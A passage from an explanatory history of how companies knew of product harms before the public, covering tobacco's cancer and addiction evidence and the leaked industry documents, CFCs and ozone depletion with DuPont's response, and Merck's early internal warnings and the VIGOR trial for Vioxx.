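
Many doctors and scientists resisted the results, which surprised Doll. Researchers then began cohort studies, which record people's habits before anyone falls ill, so that illness cannot affect what they remember. Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors. By 1964, seven cohort studies together showed about 10.8 times as many lung cancer deaths among smokers as among non-smokers, and 25 case-control studies gave a combined odds ratio of 5.43, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, published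 that evidence in January 1964, and Congress required a warning on cigarette packs from 1966.

Graham gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

### What the companies' scientists concluded

In the 1940s, some senior people in the tobacco industry knew that smoking might cause cancer. The clearest early record is from 1953, when Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, surveyed the research and cited 78 papers. He concluded that studies of patients "tend to confirm the relationship between heavy and prolonged tobacco smoking" and lung cancer. He considered the animal tests inconclusive but thought tobacco probably contained substances that cause cancer.

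Teague was an insider, but he had learned of the harm from outsiders. His survey drew on papers in journals that anyone could read. It shows what a company scientist believed three years after the two large studies of 1950. He stayed at Reynolds until 1987 and became its director of research and development.

Other company scientists soon had evidence of their own. Alan Rodgman, also at Reynolds, found several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes known causes of cancer, in the smoke of Camels. In 1956 he wrote that the company needed a way to remove them almost completely. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. A 1961 memorandum at Liggett and Myers listed cancer-causing materials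 among the contents of cigarette tobacco.

None of these men warned the public at the time. The industry did publish some research on its own workers. The American Tobacco Company compared its employees, many of them heavy smokers, with the general population and found no extra deaths. The Surgeon General's committee rejected these studies because people with jobs are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. The company also had no record of which workers smoked.

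### The "Frank Statement" of January 1954

An experiment on mice brought the cigarette companies under public pressure. Wynder, Graham and their assistant Adele Croninger painted tar from machine-smoked cigarettes on the animals' backs, and about half of them developed tumours. Time's *Beyond Any Doubt* described the work to a mass readership in late 1953, along with the studies of patients in Britain and elsewhere.

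On 4 January 1954 the companies replied with a full-page advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954). It ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. Its sponsors included the presidents of Reynolds, Philip Morris, American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson, along with several associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners. They said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and "we believe the products we make are not injurious to health". They promised to fund research through a new joint committee, guided by scientists with no interest in the industry.

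Like Kehoe with leaded gasoline, the companies treated their product as safe until somebody proved otherwise. In early 1954 they could point to eminent doctors who questioned the studies, though some of those doctors also said that the theory might have merit and needed more research. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, later said that many of its officials in 1953 expected the claims to prove false. Teague's survey shows that a Reynolds scientist took the cancer risk seriously before his company's president signed the statement, but it does not show that the president had read the survey or agreed with it.

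The defence weakened as evidence accumulated and the companies kept the same public position. George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, promised in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product was harmful. In 1957 he said there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" linking cigarettes to lung cancer. By then Rodgman had written his memo about Camel smoke. Philip Morris first told the public about the medical consensus on its website in October 1999. A few months later, its lawyers wrote that the website was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

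The joint research committee mostly avoided the question it was supposed to answer. Its first scientific chairman, Clarence Little, testified in 1960 that it had done no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. A 1969 tobacco industry memo described the strategy as "Doubt is our product", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

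### What doctors already knew about dependence

Smokers themselves noticed that it was hard to stop, and people called smoking a habit long before anyone studied nicotine. The scientific question was whether nicotine was a drug that kept people smoking, just as morphine keeps people taking opium.

Lennox Johnston, a British family doctor who campaigned against smoking, reported in *The Lancet* in 1942 that he had injected himself and other volunteers with nicotine and that smokers usually enjoyed the effect. He concluded that smoking tobacco was essentially a way of taking nicotine, just as smoking opium was a way of taking morphine. His experiment was small and informal, and few doctors followed it up. But this outsider had named both the product and the harm in print 21 years before the best-known company memo on addiction.

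Official medicine took longer. In a chapter on the tobacco habit and its benefits in the Surgeon General's report of 1964, the Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health accepted that nicotine helped to maintain the habit but classed smoking as "habituation", not addiction. It used World Health Organization definitions, under which an addict had an overpowering compulsion, tended to increase the dose and usually became physically dependent. Drugs that caused obvious intoxication, such as heroin, fitted that description better than cigarettes did. The classification was partly a choice of words, but smokers and courts could easily read it as a finding that smokers were free to stop.

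Outside researchers moved away from that view before the government did. The British psychiatrist Michael Russell described cigarette smoking as a dependence disorder in 1971, and the American Psychiatric Association added tobacco dependence to its diagnostic manual in 1980.

### Yeaman's memo and DeNoble's rats

By the early 1960s, British American Tobacco and its American subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, knew more about nicotine than the Surgeon General's committee. British American Tobacco had paid the Battelle institute in Geneva to study how nicotine acts on the body. In 1962 its scientific adviser, Charles Ellis, told company researchers that smoking was "a habit of addiction". On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a confidential memo reviewing the Geneva results, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

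Yeaman was a lawyer writing about business strategy, not trying to warn anyone. He wanted the industry to find out which substances in smoke might cause cancer and remove them, so that it could go on selling nicotine. Executives discussed giving the Geneva research to the Surgeon General's committee and decided against it. The committee classed smoking as a habit six months after Yeaman called nicotine addictive. Nobody can know whether the research would have changed the committee's view, since the definitions it used would still have been a problem.

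Philip Morris went further and ran its own animal experiments. In 1980 it hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble, who worked with Paul Mele at its laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. Part of their job was to look for a nicotine substitute that would act on the brain without straining the heart. They fitted rats with tubes so that pressing a lever delivered nicotine into a vein. The rats pressed the lever much more for nicotine than for salt water, which meant nicotine was a reinforcer, a substance an animal will work to get. Scientists use this test to judge whether a drug is likely to be addictive.

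The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted DeNoble and Mele's paper on the results in 1983, but Philip Morris made them withdraw it. In April 1984 managers told the two men to stop the experiments, kill the animals and leave. When they tried to publish again a few years later, the company threatened legal action.

The suppressed paper was important, but it did not prove everything that people later said about it. It also reported that the rats showed no sign of physical dependence when the nicotine stopped, a point that Philip Morris stressed in its defence. Outsiders had similar evidence, since Steven Goldberg and colleagues had reported in *Science* in 1981 that squirrel monkeys would work persistently for injections of nicotine. Philip Morris kept from the public a clear demonstration in rats, which other laboratories could have repeated cheaply, and the fact that its own scientists had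 produced it.

In May 1988 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop published a report concluding that cigarettes are addictive, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the processes involved resemble those in addiction to heroin and cocaine. Yeaman had reached the central point 25 years earlier, and Johnston 46 years earlier. The companies knew before the government, but not before every outside doctor. Their main advantage was in resources. Johnston had a syringe and some volunteers, while British American Tobacco and Philip Morris could pay for years of laboratory work and decide whether to release the results.

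### How the documents got out

For three decades outsiders could only guess what the tobacco companies knew. They learned this between 1994 and 1998, because former staff spoke out and courts forced the companies to release their files.

In 1988 a law firm working for Brown & Williamson hired Merrell Williams, a paralegal in Louisville, Kentucky, to sort the company's old papers to prepare for lawsuits. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages, including Yeaman's memo, and carried them out of the building. The firm laid him off in 1992. After heart surgery the next year, he blamed his illness on smoking and the stress of the work and asked for compensation. The firm sued him, and a judge ordered him not to reveal what he had read.

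In 1994 Williams gave copies to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who was helping Mississippi sue the industry, and Scruggs passed them to Congress. That May an anonymous sender using the name "Mr. Butts" also sent a box of the papers to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson tried to get them back, but California's courts refused, and the university put them online in 1995. Williams had risked jail for contempt of court. Scruggs later helped him get a house and a job, so critics could say that he had been well paid for breaking the law. His motives do not affect whether the documents were genuine, and Brown & Williamson implied that they were genuine by claiming he had stolen them.

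DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement, and he testified publicly to a House committee in April 1994 only after Philip Morris released him from it. Two weeks earlier, the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies had told the same committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Jeffrey Wigand was the most senior of the three. He ran research and development at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company dismissed him in March 1993. He began advising the Food and Drug Administration, and in 1995 he recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said the company used ammonia to increase the effect of nicotine, that it had kept a suspect flavouring in pipe tobacco over his objections, and that its chief executive had lied to Congress about addiction. CBS held the interview back because its lawyers feared Brown & Williamson would sue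 the network for helping him break his confidentiality agreement. It broadcast the interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* printed his testimony from the Mississippi case.

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for speaking out and hired investigators, who compiled a 500-page file meant to destroy his reputation. He received death threats, his marriage ended, and he lost the salary and health insurance his family relied on. The company dropped its lawsuit in 1997 as part of a wider settlement with the states. Insiders who speak out often face such retaliation, but Wigand's case also shows that an insider's warning can come late. He joined the company the year after Koop's report, so he could not have been the first to warn about addiction, but he told the public how the company had behaved.

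Most of the evidence came through lawsuits rather than from any single person. Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in 1994 and spent years fighting for access to their papers. By the time the case settled in May 1998, it had brought more than 30 million pages into public archives. Historians can now read what Teague wrote in 1953, as well as the asbestos files of Turner & Newall, because lawsuits made them available.

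### The 1998 settlement and the 2006 judgment

In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four other states had already settled. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop advertising with cartoons and billboards, and to keep their released documents on public websites. The state attorneys general also forced them to close their joint research council, the successor to the committee of 1954, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society recounts in *Blowing Smoke*. Because the suits were settled, the companies admitted no wrongdoing and no court decided what they had known.

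In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the tobacco companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. The federal government had sued them under a law against racketeering, and Kessler heard the case in Washington for nine months without a jury. Her judgment ran to more than 1,600 pages and relied heavily on the companies' own documents. An appeals court upheld most of her findings in 2009.

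Kessler could not make the companies give up their past profits, because the appeals court had ruled that the racketeering law did not allow it. She ordered them to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrective statements, including one on addiction. The statements began to appear in November 2017, after long arguments over their wording.

### The argument that everyone knew

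In court, the companies have often argued that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them. If so, nobody was deceived, and a smoker who fell ill has no claim. The industry's lawyers have hired historians to testify about what newspapers, schools and doctors had told people.

The argument has some force for cancer. *Time* had described the evidence to its readers before the "Frank Statement" appeared, and the companies themselves told 43 million people in that advertisement that researchers suspected a link. In Gallup polls in 1954, more than eight in ten Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about four in ten believed that it did. The companies had a direct interest in widening that gap and were spending money to do so.

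Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford University, told Medical Xpress that the industry was rewriting history by claiming that "everyone knew but no one had proof". In court, the first half of that claim lets the companies argue that smokers took the risk willingly, and the second half that the companies had nothing to confess. A smoker in 1962 who had read both the medical news and the companies' denials could reasonably have thought that whether smoking was harmful was still an open question.

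The defence is weaker for addiction, because the government had called smoking a habit rather than an addiction in 1964, and companies kept secret their research suggesting otherwise. The defence also assumes that people could act on what they knew. Someone who started at 15 and learned of the danger at 30 might have found it very hard to stop.

The argument that smokers chose the risk does not apply to people who never chose to smoke. The European Environment Agency devoted the tobacco chapter of its second *Late lessons* volume to second-hand smoke, which reached smokers' partners and children and the staff of bars. The industry denied that harm too, using many of the methods it had developed to defend cigarettes.

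## CFCs and a prediction made before damage was seen

In 1974 two university chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, which shields the ground from the sun's ultraviolet light. They had no sick workers or patients to study, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Scientists found the first large loss about ten years later, in a place nobody had predicted.

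### Why CFCs seemed safe

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. GM's laboratories developed them in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants that could burn, corrode metal or kill people. DuPont sold them as Freon and later found they worked well as propellants. By 1968 people were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Manufacturers also used CFCs to clean metal parts and make insulating foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that by the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

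CFCs react with almost nothing, so they do not burn and are barely toxic. For the same reason, they stay in the air for a very long time, but few people thought about this until the British scientist James Lovelock measured them.

Lovelock worked alone in a laboratory at his home. In the late 1950s he had invented a detector that could find a few molecules of a gas among a trillion molecules of air. In 1970 he detected CFCs in the wind blowing off the Atlantic onto western Ireland. He then took his detector on a research ship from England to Antarctica and found CCl₃F, one of the two main CFCs, in every sample. In 1971 he compared figures with Ray McCarthy, who ran DuPont's CFC laboratory. The amount in the air roughly matched the total ever released, so almost none had broken down.

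Lovelock was pleased, because a gas that lasted so long could help scientists trace air movements. In 1973 he wrote in *Nature* that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard", according to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*. He was right that people could safely breathe such tiny amounts, but he had not considered what would eventually happen to the gas.

### Molina and Rowland's argument

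Rowland heard about Lovelock's measurements at a workshop in Florida in January 1972, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland > Research Profile*. Rowland worked at the University of California, Irvine, and the US Atomic Energy Commission had funded his research on radioactivity since 1956. In 1973 he asked to study CCl₃F as well, and the commission agreed, provided he used his existing budget. Molina, who had just finished his doctorate, joined him and chose the problem from several that Rowland offered. Rowland (1995) recalled in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that neither had much experience of atmospheric chemistry.

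They first looked for anything in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFCs. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and natural reactions destroy most molecules that contain carbon-hydrogen bonds. None of these processes removes CFCs, which are transparent to the sunlight near the ground, hardly dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen.

CFC molecules therefore drift around until some of them reach a height of about 25 to 30 kilometres. Most of the ozone lies below that height, so it no longer protects them from the most energetic ultraviolet light, which breaks off a chlorine atom:

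- CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

Only a small fraction of the molecules are that high at any moment. Molina and Rowland calculated that an average molecule of CCl₃F would last 40 to 55 years, and one of CCl₂F₂, the other main CFC, 75 to 150 years.

The free chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can destroy more ozone. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst because it speeds up the change without being used up.

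Molina and Rowland at first expected the loss of ozone to be negligible, but changed their minds when they worked out the second reaction. A chlorine atom can also react with methane, which takes it out of the cycle for a while, but it is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone. They estimated that one chlorine atom would destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it left the stratosphere, which holds most of the atmosphere's ozone. At that rate, a tonne of chlorine would destroy about 135,000 tonnes of ozone, and people were releasing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the ozone layer would not vanish, but it would become thinner and let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

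Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already described the chlorine cycle in 1973, while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland discovered that spray cans and refrigerators were a much larger source of chlorine. Rowland sent a draft to the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who invited him to lecture in Stockholm. *Nature* published the paper in June 1974.

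In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amount of CCl₃F fell with height almost exactly as Molina and Rowland had calculated. This confirmed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke up there, although it did not show that any ozone had been lost.

### What the makers knew before 1974

Company scientists already had part of the argument. On 13 September 1971 H. G. Bryce, who worked for the chemical company 3M, answered a colleague's memo about a claim that there was "no natural sink" for such gases. Bryce (1971), in *Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons*, thought that CFCs would probably lose their chlorine in the upper atmosphere, "where ultraviolet radiation is quite strong". He included ozone in his reaction, but he expected it to attack what remained of the CFC molecule and did not ask what the chlorine would do to the ozone. Bryce's memo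 is public because Minnesota later sued 3M over pollution from other fluorine compounds.

In 1972 DuPont invited the world's CFC makers to a meeting on "The Ecology of Fluorocarbons". In the invitation, DuPont put emissions at nearly a billion pounds a year and noted that the gases might be accumulating in the air. It proposed to study "any effects which the compounds may produce on plants or animals" (quoted in Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, 2018). Nineteen companies eventually joined a panel that funded research by outside scientists. The panel had committed about $18 million by February 1986, according to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Recent Research Results and Future Directions* (1986).

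Ward (1976), in *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*, described reassuring early results to the cosmetics trade on behalf of DuPont. Researchers in California had found that CFCs did not contribute to smog. Camille Sandorfy of the University of Montreal had shown that energetic ultraviolet light could break up CFCs, which would release chlorine in the stratosphere, but in early 1974 the industry expected this chlorine to turn into chloride and return harmlessly to the oceans.

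The makers therefore knew before Molina and Rowland's paper that CFCs lasted a long time and would release chlorine high in the atmosphere. To predict ozone loss, they also needed the cycle Stolarski and Cicerone had described, in which chlorine destroys ozone. No known document shows that an employee made the connection or warned managers of ozone loss before June 1974. The evidence is incomplete, because lawsuits have not opened DuPont's files on CFCs as fully as they opened the tobacco companies' files.

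The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to its 2001 volume classes ozone damage before 1974 as a case of "ignorance", meaning that nobody knew the harm was possible. That seems fair, although the industry's scientists were only one chemical reaction away from discovering that it was possible. Lovelock is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider, because Ward counted his measurements as part of the industry's programme, but he did not raise the alarm. Molina and Rowland raised it, and they were clearly outsiders.

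### The industry's reply and the spray-can ban

Later in 1974 Molina and Rowland held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had sued over leaded gasoline. They said a 10% loss of ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. Andersen and colleagues report that the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested the two men were Soviet agents. Colleagues of Rowland later said no chemistry department invited him to lecture between 1975 and 1985.

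In a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont promised that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone loss, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The promise left DuPont free to decide which evidence was reputable. Greenpeace (1997), which campaigned against the company, quotes the advertisement and notes that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

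DuPont's case for waiting was more serious than the chairman's remark. Ward calculated in 1976 that waiting until 1978 for better research would destroy at most another 0.5% of the world's ozone. American spray cans would destroy just over 0.1%, a loss that would expose people to about as much extra ultraviolet light as moving eight miles towards the equator. He also pointed out that chemists had just found a reaction that might weaken the chlorine cycle. The company supported a bill that would have required a finding of probable harm before the government restricted CFCs, a milder version of Kehoe's rule. Ward's arithmetic was reasonable for a two-year delay, but most uses of CFCs remained unrestricted for more than a decade.

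Many consumers began to avoid CFC sprays, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Oregon passed the first state ban that June, and it took effect in March 1977. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory and predicted that ozone would eventually fall by 6% to 7.5% if emissions stayed at their 1973 level. But it advised the US government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal agencies still proposed a phase-out that October, and their ban on nonessential CFC sprays took effect in 1978.

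Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Companies could switch to cheaper hydrocarbon gases or sell pumps and roll-on sticks instead, and nearly all American manufacturers had done so before the ban. Canada and Sweden also banned CFC sprays, but most of Europe kept using them.

### The ozone hole

The case for further rules then weakened. The National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to about 16% at the end of the 1970s, then cut it to 2–4% in its 1982 and 1983 reports. In the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), the makers' research panel told a UN committee that ground measurements indicated slight increases in ozone. In 1980 the EPA had proposed extending the restrictions to other uses, but the new Reagan administration had little interest. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. By the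 mid-1980s, growing sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for lost spray-can sales.

The British Antarctic Survey, a public research body, had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since the 1950s. The world average is about 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick at the ground. At Halley Bay the October average was 300 to 320 in the 1960s but fell below 200 in 1984. Joe Farman and his colleagues published these figures in May 1985 and suggested that CFCs were responsible.

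Shigeru Chubachi reported low ozone readings from a Japanese Antarctic station in 1984, before Farman's team published theirs, but he did not realise how important they were. Andersen and colleagues argue that Farman went beyond his evidence when he blamed CFCs, since he had shown only that ozone fell as CFCs rose. Chlorine did turn out to be the cause, helped by reactions that the forecasts had left out. These reactions take place on the surfaces of ice clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter, and they turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns in spring.

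NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had recorded the same loss. Its software marked any value below 180 Dobson units as a probable error, because nobody had seen one so low, but it did not throw the readings away, as a popular story claims. NASA scientists noticed a cluster of these marked readings in 1984. They checked them against data from the South Pole ground station, where a measuring mistake made ozone look normal, so they hesitated. They were preparing to present the readings at an August 1985 conference when Farman's paper appeared. The satellite data then showed that the hole covered the whole south polar region. According to Rowland, the lowest October values fell from 250 Dobson units in 1979 to 175 in 1983 and 125 in 1987.

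### DuPont changes sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence for the company. They found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested, and recommended holding output at its current level. Senior managers agreed. That September DuPont publicly supported a UN treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide. These insiders changed company policy, but they did so 12 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, using models much like those outside scientists had already used.

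The advice also suited DuPont's business. Spare capacity after the spray-can ban had kept prices low, and the main CFCs made little profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that this interest shaped the treaty, together with the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules.

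Profit alone cannot explain the timing. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but then stopped working on them. European makers could also expect to profit from substitutes, yet Britain's ICI resisted controls for longer than DuPont did. Unlike DuPont, European makers could still sell CFCs for spray cans at home, and they had less reason to fear new national rules. Commercial interest helps to explain why DuPont, the largest producer, supported the treaty, but the ozone hole had put CFCs back on the political agenda.

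On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Three senators reminded DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, of the 1975 promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the company still did not think the evidence required it to stop production. Eleven days later an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

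Governments later turned the 50% cut into a full phase-out, and developed countries ended nearly all production by 1996. The treaty has stopped 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Andersen and colleagues. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last a long time in the air. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries kept to their existing policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

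## Vioxx and the warning in the company's own trial

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that the American company Merck sold, mainly for arthritis, from May 1999. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then over 80 million people had taken it. Outsiders gave the first warnings about leaded gasoline and CFCs, but the first people known to have raised the possibility of heart trouble from Vioxx were Merck scientists, who discussed it privately in 1996. The first strong evidence also came from a trial run by Merck.

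### Why blocking one enzyme might cause clots

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 helps produce pain and swelling, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach. Blocking both relieves pain but can make the stomach bleed. Gurkirpal Singh, a rheumatologist at Stanford University, estimated that each year such bleeding put more than 103,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500. Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so its main selling point was safety.

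The two enzymes also affect the blood, as Karha and Topol (2004) explain in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*. Platelets, the cells that start a clot, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them stick together and narrows blood vessels. COX-2 helps make prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects. A drug that blocks only COX-2 reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which could make clotting more likely. A clot in an artery of the heart or brain can cause a heart attack or a stroke.

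Scientists could therefore suspect two problems. Aspirin permanently disables COX-1 in platelets, which helps prevent heart attacks, and other older painkillers might do the same more weakly. If Vioxx merely lacked this protection, people taking it would have more heart attacks than people on an older painkiller, but no more than people taking nothing. If Vioxx also promoted clots, people taking it would have more heart attacks than either group. Only a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo, a dummy pill, could clearly distinguish the two possibilities.

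### Merck's memos and FitzGerald's finding

Merck's early discussions became public through lawsuits and a Senate Finance Committee hearing, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), held seven weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx. On 21 November 1996 a Merck scientist wrote to three colleagues about a large trial they were planning. He expected patients on Vioxx to have more heart trouble than patients on an older painkiller, because the older drug would act on platelets. This memo counts as the first alarm, although he predicted only that Vioxx would compare badly with other drugs.

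In early 1997 Merck's scientists discussed by email whether to let patients in the trial take aspirin. If they took it, aspirin's damage to the stomach might hide the advantage of Vioxx. If they did not, the Vioxx group might have more heart attacks, which one scientist feared would "kill the drug". Singh told the senators that the scientists were also exploring ways to leave out people with weak hearts so that the problem would not show. Sandra Kweder of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave an ordinary scientific reason for barring aspirin: it might have caused extra bleeding and confused the results. That reason is sound for a trial about stomachs, but barring aspirin left doctors with little information about the patients most at risk. In one later study, 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease.

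In 1998 Doug Watson, another Merck scientist, compared the rate of serious heart problems among Vioxx patients with the rate among untreated people in the company's other trials. The rate was 28% higher for men taking Vioxx, which could have been due to chance, and more than twice as high for women taking it, which probably was not. This evidence was weak because people in separate trials may differ in other ways. Singh believed Merck never published the analysis.

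By then Merck also had evidence that Vioxx might do harm directly. Garret FitzGerald, a specialist in blood clotting at the University of Pennsylvania, found in a 1997 Merck-funded study that the drug interfered with prostacyclin. He showed the company his results before publishing them. According to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008), he then had to resist requests to tone down his conclusion and remove references to other researchers' supporting work. Merck followed up the finding without him. When he suggested that Merck and a competitor study the risk, both turned him down.

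Like Doll at Rochdale, FitzGerald counts as an insider for this finding, but he had a university post and could publish it. In 1999, the year Vioxx went on sale, his group reported in a scientific journal that COX-2 drugs reduce prostacyclin, so other specialists could read about the mechanism.

Maria Lourdes Villalba, who reviewed Vioxx for the FDA, noticed a possible problem before approval. In six-week trials, one of 412 patients on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event (0.24%), compared with 12 of 1,631 on Vioxx (0.74%). Villalba wrote that it was "impossible to answer with complete certainty" whether the drug raised the risk, and that a larger database was needed. She was right to be cautious, because a second event in the placebo group would have cut the ratio between the two rates from about 3 to about 1.5. Fewer than 800 patients had taken the standard doses for more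 than a year when the FDA approved the drug in May 1999.

### The VIGOR trial

Merck began its large trial, VIGOR, in January 1999. The researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose, 50 milligrams a day, was twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. The trial had no placebo group, because patients taking a placebo would have had to go without pain relief. Its main purpose was to count serious stomach and gut problems. It excluded people who took aspirin or had recently had heart trouble.

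The FDA later calculated these rates per 100 patients treated for a year:

| Outcome | Vioxx | Naproxen | Vioxx rate divided by naproxen rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious upper stomach or gut event | 2.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Heart attack alone | 0.74 | 0.15 | 4.9 |

Claims that Vioxx "doubled" the risk and claims that it raised the risk fivefold often refer to different outcomes in the same trial. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, worked out the trade-off for the senators. Among 1,000 patients treated for a year, Vioxx would prevent about 24 stomach events, eight of them severe, but six more people would have heart attacks. Patients usually recover fully from the stomach events, while about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal.

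Merck had the trial's results by March 2000. That month Edward Scolnick, its head of research, emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular ("CV") events "are clearly there" and called this a "shame". Scolnick was one of Merck's leaders, so no one had to pass the warning up to them. Merck announced the results that spring, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published them in November.

Readers of the journal could easily have missed the heart attack danger. Berman notes in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021) that the article gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart attack results as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx. Readers therefore saw a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen instead of one above four for Vioxx.

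The article also reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group instead of 20, against four on naproxen. The researchers later explained that they had stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped collecting other data. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern", stating that at least two of the authors had known about the three missing cases before publication. Other authors replied that the cases did not change the conclusions. Adding them raises the ratio between the two groups from 4.25 to 5, so the danger was visible either way. But counting harms over a shorter period than benefits favours the drug, and Merck bought most of the journal's 929,000 reprints of the article. Merck gave the FDA the full figures, so the omission misled doctors who read the article but not the regulator.

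### Could naproxen explain the difference?

Merck's public explanation was that naproxen had protected the heart, not that Vioxx had harmed it. The VIGOR trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

The difference was so large that this explanation was unlikely. The heart attack rate was 80% lower on naproxen than on Vioxx, so if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks. In the 1996 memo, Merck's scientists had assumed that aspirin prevents only 25–30%. A drug that prevents 30% would make a harmless rival look about 1.4 times as risky, not five times. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled 11 studies of naproxen users in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) and estimated that naproxen cut heart attacks by only 14%, which would make a harmless rival look about 1.2 times as risky.

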